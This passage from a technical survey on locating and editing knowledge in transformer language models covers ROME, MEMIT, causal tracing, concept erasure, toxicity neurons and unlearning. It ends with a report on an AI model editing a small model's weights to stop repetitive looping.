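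MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. For GPT-J, tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds a new hidden state at layer 8 that would produce each new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. The method recomputes the activations after each layer, because every edit changes the input to the next one. The change to each layer's output matrix is

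ΔW = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K holds one activation pattern per fact, R holds the output changes that the layer should supply, and C₀ is a scaled version of ROME's C. For a single fact with pattern a₀ and required change r, this becomes

ΔW = r(C₀⁻¹a₀)ᵀ / (1 + a₀ᵀC₀⁻¹a₀)

ROME uses the same formula without the 1 in the denominator, so it produces the required output exactly, while MEMIT falls somewhat short of it to preserve what the layer already does. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer on 96.7% of prompts when edited with MEMIT, and on 21.0% when edited with ROME one fact at a time.

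### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

The agreement between tracing and editing in GPT-2 XL was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many had their strongest effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured

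rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are those of the answer the edit is meant to produce. If tracing shows where to edit, the score should be higher at layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

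In a regression analysis, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

Those figures probably make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, each closer to causal tracing in some respect:

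| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Normal | Make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make the true answer more likely |

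They combined these with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or of five. Across the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

The one partial exception was Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with at most about 1.5 elsewhere. This seems to be because Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even there an editor would do better to always choose an early-to-middle layer than to follow the tracing result for each fact.

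The results were similar with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with a localization method that sets states to zero. They may not carry over to larger models or to knowledge that doesn't fit into short English sentences.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Because layers add to a shared state, an edit in one layer can override what several others have written, much as in the invented model. They also argue that tracing finds where a state carries information about the answer, which need not be where changing the weights would work best. Tracing did help to identify the right token and the role of MLPs, so their result is mainly a reason not to use it to choose a layer for each fact.

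### Later tests of tracing

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed the weak link between tracing and edit success, and uses gradients instead to choose which layers to edit. The link may be weak partly because a fact's traced location depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three different prompts, but a weight edit has to work for all three.

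Editing the layer with the largest effect can harm the model. In Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, the MLPs' effect at the subject's last token peaks in the lowest layers, but *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that editing those layers significantly damaged the models' general abilities, and used middle layers instead. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order. The best layers to edit overlapped with the layers identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by testing edits directly.

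Other results are more favourable to localization. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers of Gemma 3 with editing layers chosen by causal tracing. Both edits succeeded on about 95% of the direct tests, but on a finer test of generalization the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three 70.9. *GROM* (2026), a method for making models forget material, selects layers by their estimated contribution to the output. These layers did better than a random set of the same size on all four benchmarks, but the margin varied widely and the comparison used only one random set.

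*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localization helps mainly with factual knowledge, which depends on MLPs. During further training, the attention heads behind a skill tend to change more than the MLPs behind a fact, so a location found beforehand can become outdated. This is a problem for gradual fine-tuning but not for a single-step edit.

### Editing the lookup stage

Whether localization helps may depend on which part of the computation it finds. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides factual recall into two stages. MLPs first look up a subject's attributes, and later components extract the one that answers the prompt. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to tend to identify components in the extraction stage. Editing those components could block one route to the answer while leaving the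 fact accessible through other routes.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by changing which sport the models associate with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state at each layer, and chose the MLPs at the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first found the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that feed into those components. They fine-tuned the chosen parts on the new answers, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and performance on ordinary text. The traced and random selections had the same number of parameters as the lookup selection.

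In the main test, models trained on sentences such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of" answered questions about the edited athletes in a new format, multiple choice. Editing the lookup stage beat the other selections by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. It was also the most robust on CounterFact. When the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to golf, most selections did about equally well, with the lookup stage slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions.

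Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits to traced components, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. Similarly, linear classifiers in early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after edits to traced components.

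This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether an edit worked immediately on prompts much like the original. Edits to many different layers can pass that test and still fail in another format. The retraining result rests on narrower evidence, because only the task with individual athletes could distinguish between the methods. In the other tasks, retraining restored the original answers too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

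### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often argue the reverse, that because an edit worked, they must have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they chose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. To each head's output, they added the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. This made the model more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

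That is weaker evidence for the location than it looks, because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. A random head may have failed only because its vector was poor. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective alone, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true from false answers.

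These edits were less local than "a single head" suggests. Each had the form

change = (v · z) W_O b

where z contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and W_O is the attention output matrix. Wang and Veitch restricted b to the chosen head, which limits where the edit can write. They did not restrict v, so the strength of the edit could depend on every head in the layer. The experiment shows that one head's output space is enough to steer the model, but not that the head's own activity contains the necessary information.

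The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model. The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may have been special in some way that doesn't affect the text the model writes. Still, if a random location works equally well, success at the chosen one is no reason to prefer it. The simple edit did produce different results on the two sets of heads, which suggests that success is stronger evidence about a location when the edit has little freedom to adapt to it.

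### Edits that open a new pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can succeed in a component that the model doesn't use for the task. Its smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x. The first value has no effect, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero.

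Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the state from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first value differs by 4 between the runs, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. The patch produces this output while leaving the third value unchanged, even though that is the only value that normally carries the input to the output.

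MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 activations feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions in the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, which it should complete with "Mary". They then trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP to make it prefer "John":

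| What they patched | Reduction in Mary's lead over John |
|---|---|
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that W_out ignores | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% (the lead grew) |

A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same kind of check. Removing the part that the relevant attention heads ignore reduced its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Makelov and colleagues also connected this to fact editing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention along one direction of the activations closely reproduced ROME's edits. When they removed the part of that direction that W_out ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found no link between tracing results and editing success. Makelov and colleagues don't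 count this against the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the MLP stored the fact. They didn't test whether related facts changed as they should.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such directions are real features of the network, and that the test also rejects good ones. In the small network, they remove the part of the third value's direction that the output ignores, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But they don't rescale the remaining direction to unit length. Doing so brings the patched output back to 5, and the same procedure also gives 5 for the dormant pathway. With only one output, this test can't distinguish the two, so the example does little to settle the dispute.

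Their stronger objection is that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share such a signal, so it matters that this direction removes nearly half of Mary's lead. They also found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain if the directions represent something the MLP has learned.

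*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. If one direction in the MLP has an effect of 46.7% and the whole has an effect of −8%, the rest must contribute roughly −55%. A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour directions for which the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

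In Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the state just before the output along a trained direction shifted the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess at that point in the network disappeared across fourteen models. ROME's search for y₀ also rewards a high probability for the new answer, so its success probably depends more on the search than on the choice of layer.

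### Choosing a location from a word readout

A word readout is weaker evidence of location than causal tracing, because it involves no intervention. Hase and colleagues didn't test readouts, but if tracing is such a poor guide to the best layer for editing a given fact, the layer where a word ranks highest is unlikely to be a better one. That layer may also be at the wrong stage of the computation. The logit lens tends to show an answer most clearly in late layers, after the model has looked up the fact, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that an edit there can leave the fact intact.

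Their classifiers are a more encouraging precedent, since they too only read the hidden state. They located the lookup stage by finding where information about the sport first increased, rather than where it was strongest. An editor could look for the same rise in a word's rank, although the classifiers only had to distinguish three sports and needed training on known answers.

A readout also describes only one of the two vectors in a rank-one edit. The edit adds u whenever the activations match v, and projecting u onto the vocabulary shows which words it promotes directly. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits worked because of a part of v that the original W_out maps to zero, so passing that part through W_out and projecting the result onto the vocabulary would show nothing.

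*From Latents to Wires* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens only to propose components and runs a causal test before editing them. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) also tests the weights themselves by transplanting them between models, because a component can take part in a behaviour without being a good place to change it. Wang and Veitch's experiments suggest training the same kind of edit, with the same number of free parameters, at several random locations as a further control. If those edits work as well as the one at the location the readout picked, the readout hasn't helped to choose the weights, even if the edited model now gives the right answer.

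## Edits that were chosen from word readouts

Researchers have been using word readouts to decide what to change in a model since at least 2022. Some chose their targets from the words alone, while others also ran a causal test first. Some then edited the weights, while others steered the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. Because steering leaves the stored weights alone, its results can suggest a weight edit but don't show whether that edit would work.

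### Raising columns that read as polite words

Geva and colleagues wanted to make GPT-2 less toxic. They had found that its MLPs work mainly by promoting words, so they reasoned that promoting harmless words would make toxic ones less likely. They searched the top 30 tokens of each MLP column for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten columns, all from the upper half of the model's 24 layers. One had "peaceful", "stable", "healthy" and "calm" near the top, and another had many versions of "thank". The search took less than five minutes, and they did not try to improve the selection afterwards.

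They then fixed the activations of these ten neurons at 3, a fairly high value, whatever the input. This was steering, because W_out stayed the same, but it has an exact equivalent in weights. With neuron j held at 3, the layer's output is

MLP(x) = 3wⱼ + the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all other neurons

GPT-2's MLPs also add a constant vector, the bias, to their output, so setting the column wⱼ to zero and adding 3wⱼ to the bias would have the same effect. The intervention gave the model a constant push towards polite words, and the ten neurons no longer responded to the text.

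Geva and colleagues tested this on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations. They generated 20 tokens after each prompt and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Intervention | Toxic continuations | Continuations with threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
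| None | 58.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked columns | 30.8% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten columns with inoffensive word lists | 52.7% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Lowering words that the model itself links to toxicity | 37.2% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| Banning a list of words | 46.9% | 16.3% | not given |

The third row is the closest thing to a control. Geva and colleagues used Perspective to score the word list of every column, then drew ten columns at random from those with very low toxicity scores. Even though Perspective also scored the output, these columns had much less effect than the hand-picked ones, so it did matter which words the columns promoted.

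But this was a single random draw, and the ten random columns also raised perplexity less, so part of the difference may come from the size of the disturbance. A stricter control would use columns whose readouts are about something unrelated, such as sports, and that raise perplexity by the same amount. Perplexity was also the only side effect measured, and its 17% rise doesn't show whether the model could still write accurately about, say, a violent crime.

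### Deleting directions that read as a topic

Millidge and Black (2022), in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, looked for readable directions in whole weight matrices instead of single columns. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The vectors p₁, p₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the q vectors. If W writes into the residual stream, the p vectors are the directions it adds. Millidge and Black projected such directions in GPT-2 onto the vocabulary, and many of the resulting word lists had a single topic.

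They then deleted individual pieces σₖpₖqₖᵀ from the weights. For a matrix W that writes into the residual stream, this is the same edit as removing the direction pₖ from its output, because the p vectors are perpendicular and so W − pₖpₖᵀW equals W − σₖpₖqₖᵀ.

A deletion changed the logits of words related to the topic more than those of other words. This is roughly what the direct effect predicts, since the matrix can no longer write the direction that raised those words. The result supports the readout as a description of what the matrix adds, but it isn't evidence that the model loses its knowledge of the topic, because other layers can still supply that knowledge.

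### Erasing a concept from many columns

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to remove all of a model's knowledge about a concept such as Harry Potter or guns. Their method, PISCES, relies on sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained to split MLP outputs into features. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its columns, so they applied the same autoencoders to the columns. The method has four steps:

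1. Project the direction of every feature onto the vocabulary. Keep features whose top or bottom tokens are mostly about the concept, then check the selection by hand.
2. Split each column w into amounts of the features, so that w ≈ m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + …, where d₁ is the direction of the first feature and m₁ is its amount.
3. For each selected feature, find the largest amount M in any column. Select the columns whose amount is at least τM, where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1.
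4. In those columns, change the amount to −μM, where μ sets the strength of the edit, and rebuild the column from its features.

The last step reverses a feature's contribution instead of just deleting it. Suppose a feature for Hogwarts has an amount of 2 in one column and a maximum of 4 across all columns. With τ = 0.4 the column qualifies, and with μ = 1 the amount changes from 2 to −4. Whenever the neuron is active, it now suppresses words about Hogwarts twice as strongly as it used to promote them, even in texts that have nothing to do with Harry Potter.

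Rebuilding a column also slightly changes everything else the column writes, because the autoencoder reproduces it imperfectly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these errors could add up and harm the model if they edited every column, so the third step selects only some columns.

The researchers used PISCES to erase eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-it. They compared it with MEMIT and three other methods, trying 100 settings of each method for every concept and model. RMU fine-tunes the model with an emphasis on its hidden states, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights based on the model's output probabilities. AlphaEdit edits facts directly, like MEMIT, and did worse than PISCES on every measure. The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's performance. Lower scores are better in the second column, and higher scores are better in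 the third and fourth.

| Model and method | Questions about the concept | Questions about similar topics | General knowledge | Questions about the concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
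| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

For the last column, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, after filtering out text that contained answers to the test questions. If the model could then answer those questions again, the edit had only suppressed the knowledge.

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were nearly tied before retraining, and PISCES did better only afterwards. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining about as well as PISCES, but it also destroyed much of the model's other knowledge. PISCES therefore had the best overall balance. Retraining still brought the two models back to about half and two thirds of their original accuracy, so much of the knowledge had survived the removal of the readable features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the method doesn't change the attention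 heads, which may also store knowledge.

PISCES chose features from the readout without a causal test. A separate set of questions then helped to choose τ and μ, so the strength of the edit did depend on a behavioural test. The experiment compares PISCES with other complete methods, but not with a version of PISCES that chooses features another way, so it doesn't isolate how much the readout contributed.

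Some indirect evidence comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who rated how well the word lists of the selected Gemma features matched each concept. The better the match, the less accurate the edited model tended to be on that concept (a correlation of −0.72). The edits worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium. The more features were selected for a concept, the less general knowledge the model tended to retain (a correlation of −0.64). Both correlations are based on only eleven concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that projecting features onto the vocabulary is less reliable in early layers, where the method could easily miss relevant features.

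### Building an edit from a readable gradient

The projects so far used readouts to pick out existing parts of the model. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) instead used them to work out what an edit should write, by projecting gradients onto the vocabulary. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and a training step subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights.

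The gradient of an MLP's output matrix has thousands of columns, but for a single prompt it has a simple structure:

gradient = the sum of δaᵀ over the prompt's tokens

Here a is the list of activations at a token, and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the MLP's output at that token. Every column of the gradient is a combination of the δ vectors, so a researcher only has to read one vector per token.

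At the end of the network, and leaving out the final normalization, δ is easy to calculate. Let uₖ be the unembedding row of token k, pₖ the probability the model gives it, and t the token that the edit is meant to produce. Then

δ = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … − u_t

If the target in the invented model is Paris instead of Rome, δ is about (0.22, −0.97, 0.33). Projecting it onto the vocabulary gives Rome 0.44, bread 0.33, "the" 0.11 and Paris −0.75. Paris ranks last, but training subtracts the gradient, so the update adds a direction whose projection ranks Paris first.

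This vector, δ, also passes back to earlier layers through the residual stream. Katz and colleagues computed gradients for 100 false facts in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. When δ at the prompt's last token was projected onto the vocabulary, the target was among the lowest-ranked tokens in most layers. When they edited GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the readouts were mostly "Paris", with a few related words such as "Macron". The pattern was weaker in the first layers.

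They then skipped the gradient and wrote the target's unembedding row directly into the weights:

new W = W + c u_t aᵀ

This rank-one edit needs only one run of the model, with *a* taken from the prompt's last token. The readout supplied the direction *u_t* but not the layer, so they tried the edit at different depths of GPT-2 XL. They chose layer 35 of 48 and *c* = 0.24 because that setting did best on the same benchmark that they report, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

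| Method | New answer to the original prompt | New answer to a paraphrase | Right answer about similar subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% | 93.6 |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% | 137.4 |
| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% | 103.4 |
| Writing the target's direction into layer 35 | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% | 93.7 |

The two edits of layer 35 gave similar results on the facts. Writing in the word had most of the effect that training had, which supports the reading of the gradient. ROME's average perplexity varied enormously between edits, so a few very damaging edits probably account for most of the increase.

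Writing in the word direction almost halved the model's accuracy on similar subjects, but perplexity rose by only about 0.1%. An editor who checked only perplexity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Like any rank-one edit, this one affects other prompts with similar activations. Katz and colleagues suspect that prompts about similar subjects share the activation patterns they edited, and their edit lacks the factor C⁻¹ that ROME uses to limit such side effects. They present the method as a case study and caution that a high success rate may reflect a shift in the model's output more than a change in what it knows.

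### Toxic columns and preference training

Geva and colleagues reduced toxicity without looking for its source, whereas Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the columns in GPT-2 that promote toxic language. They trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic text from hidden states, then picked the MLP columns most similar to the classifier's direction. Many of these columns gave lists of insults and obscenities when projected onto the vocabulary. Subtracting them from the residual stream made the model's output less toxic, which is causal evidence supporting the readout.

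Next they trained the model to prefer non-toxic continuations, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Training hardly changed the toxic columns. The model learned to avoid activating them instead, and making a few of the corresponding neurons easier to activate brought the toxic output back.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) tested whether silencing the toxic neurons would have the same effect as DPO. In four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the reduction came from activation changes spread over many other neurons, some of which wrote less in the toxic direction after DPO, while others wrote more in the opposite direction.

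The two sets of results are compatible. The columns that Lee and colleagues found can produce toxic text, but it doesn't follow that training makes a model safer mainly by silencing them. A search for columns with strikingly toxic word lists will miss thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. Zeroing only the few columns it finds might reduce toxicity, but probably wouldn't reproduce what DPO does.

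### Testing columns before disabling them

Unlearning methods, which train a model to forget something, can also leave readable columns in place. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched the MLPs of a LLaMA and an OLMo model for columns whose word lists describe one concrete concept. They wanted columns that strongly affect what the model writes about that concept and have little effect on unrelated ones. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers 285 concepts.

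Standard unlearning stopped the models from giving information about a concept, but it barely changed the corresponding columns and mostly suppressed them while the models ran. When Hong and colleagues disabled the columns directly, the models lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to recover it.

The loss of knowledge is partly a result of how the columns were selected. The benchmark included only columns that affected their concept, so disabling them was likely to work. The improved resistance to attacks is more informative, because the columns weren't selected for it. For someone editing weights, it would be even more useful to know what share of columns with a clear word list fail the causal test, since that is the risk of relying on the words alone.

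Hong and colleagues treat disabling these columns as a minimum requirement for forgetting, because other weights also encode the concept. The retraining results for PISCES support this view.

### Choosing deeper layers for indirect questions

Zhang and colleagues used a readout to choose layers instead of columns. As described earlier, they traced the failure of standard edits on indirect questions to the deeper MLP layers of GPT-J. Their test of PMET, a method similar to MEMIT that edits layers 3 to 8, fits that explanation. On questions that require two facts, the model gave the right new answer 64.3% of the time when the edited fact came first in the chain, but only 2.9% of the time when it came second.

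Their own method, IFMET, starts with the same edit and then makes a second one in layers 16 to 20. To put the new capital of Spain into these deeper layers, it uses a prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The second edit acts at the prompt's last token, where the logit lens had shown the unstated subject, whereas PMET acts at the subject's name.

The choice of layers rests on two causal tests, the second weaker than the first. Zhang and colleagues tested the hidden state by measuring the effect on the model's final output. They tested the MLPs by reading the answer's probability from the same layer, so this test depends partly on the readout it was supposed to check.

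They then removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives results for single edits on a subset of the questions.

| Edit | Right on indirect questions | New answer preferred on direct questions | Neighbouring facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.9% | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| IFMET, with the second edit in shallow layers | 15.1% | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| IFMET, with direct prompts in the second edit | 17.7% | 100% | 77.7% |
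| Second edit only | 23.1% | 66.6% | 62.6% |

The third row is a good control for depth. The second edit used the same indirect prompts as the full method, but in shallow layers it brought no improvement, so the gain can't come just from using prompts that resemble the test questions. However, the experiment didn't include other deep layers, such as 11 to 15, which might have worked as well. It therefore doesn't show that the readout and the causal tests found the best layers.

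The full method changed noticeably more neighbouring facts than PMET did. Editing the shallow layers with indirect prompts changed about as many as the full method, while editing the deep layers with direct prompts changed hardly any. The side effect therefore seems to come more from the prompts than from the depth of the edit.

On all 3,000 questions, IFMET raised accuracy from 17.0% to 31.0% when the model could reason step by step. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4% on questions where the edited facts came last, but the model still gave the old answer to 24.3% of them. The results were similar on LLaMA-2-7B. Accuracy on indirect questions rose from 16.4% to 28.4%, and the share of neighbouring facts that stayed the same fell from 73.4% to 65.5%.

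### Choosing features to steer

The most direct evidence that readouts help with selection comes from steering experiments, in which a researcher adds or amplifies a sparse-autoencoder feature's direction in the hidden state. These experiments can show which direction is worth adding, but they don't identify which weights to edit to produce it.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual descriptions of features, based on the texts that activate them, with descriptions based on their effects on the output, including the words their directions project to. The output-based descriptions were better at predicting the effects of steering with a feature, and combining both kinds worked best overall. Because of this finding, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the features for PISCES by vocabulary projection.

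In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text it responds to, and an output score, for how much amplifying it promotes the words in its own readout. Few features scored high on both. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded the features with low output scores, which made it competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

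The output score tests a readout causally, by amplifying the feature and checking whether it has the effect its word list predicts. Before changing any weights, an editor could test an MLP column the same way, by raising the neuron's activation and seeing whether the top words on its list become more likely.

### The six edits compared

| Work | How the target was chosen | What changed | Comparison | Effect on the target behaviour | Measured side effects |
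|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Readout alone | Activations of ten neurons | Ten columns with inoffensive word lists | Toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8% | Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3 |
| Millidge and Black | Readout alone | Weights: single directions in a matrix | Logits of unrelated words | Relatively large change in related logits | Relatively small change in other logits |
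| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Readout and a check by hand | Weights: many MLP columns | Four other methods | Accuracy on the concept fell to 14.3% (Gemma) and 7.7% (Llama) of the original | Accuracy on similar topics fell to 84.1% and 87.6% of the original |
| Katz and colleagues | Readout for the direction, trial and error for the layer | Weights: one MLP output matrix | Fine-tuning the same layer; other editing methods | New answer rose from 0.4% to 99.4% | Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 11.2% to 6.0% |
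| Hong and colleagues | Readout, then a causal test | Weights: MLP columns that read as one concept | Standard unlearning | Loss of the associated knowledge | Little influence on unrelated concepts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Readout, then causal tests | Weights: MLP layers 16–20 as well as 3–8 | Editing layers 3–8 only | Accuracy on indirect questions rose from 15.9% to 28.4% | Unchanged neighbouring facts fell from 78.6% to 69.9% |

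## Editing Qwen3.5-0.8B with directions built from token readouts

In the edits described so far, researchers decided what to change. In November 2026, several groups instead had a language model find what was going wrong inside a smaller model and change its weights without gradients. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) named the practice and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23, and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. Their edit didn't use token readouts, but a follow-up on the same model did.

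### The looping problem and the first edit

In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and 7.9% were correct.

Astra could analyse the weights in Python and had 50 requests to run Qwen on practice problems or on texts of its choice. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes from the published logs how it built the edit:

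1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it, and ran Qwen on all eight.
2. It averaged the hidden states at one layer over the looping texts, subtracted the average over the productive ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the direction u.
3. In the MLPs of layers 15 and 19, it picked the 64 columns that wrote the most u on looping text, and changed each column w to w − 6(u · w)u.

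Subtracting (u · w)u once would remove the column's component along u. Subtracting it six times reverses that component, so a column that used to add 1 along u now adds −5.

Astra reached these settings by trial and error, testing each version on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Direction removed from every column | 33% |
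| Twice that change | 43% |
| Three times that change | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| Six times the change, 64 columns per layer | 55% |

The final edit in Franzen's (2026) *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* changed 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model. It raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell to 33.1%. Scores also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on school maths problems (GSM8K) and from 21.0% to 62.3% on instruction following (IFEval). The search took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including time lost to an outage.

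These gains come mostly from letting the model finish. Syed (2026) found in *A Bias in Disguise* that the unedited Qwen scores 41.0% on MATH-500 with thinking switched off. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that Astra was run only once for each request budget and that a larger budget didn't always help. With 25 requests, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and instruction following was worse than with 10. But the edit itself held up when Syed re-ran the edited model, which scored 52.1% counting only finished, correct answers.

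### Building a direction from words

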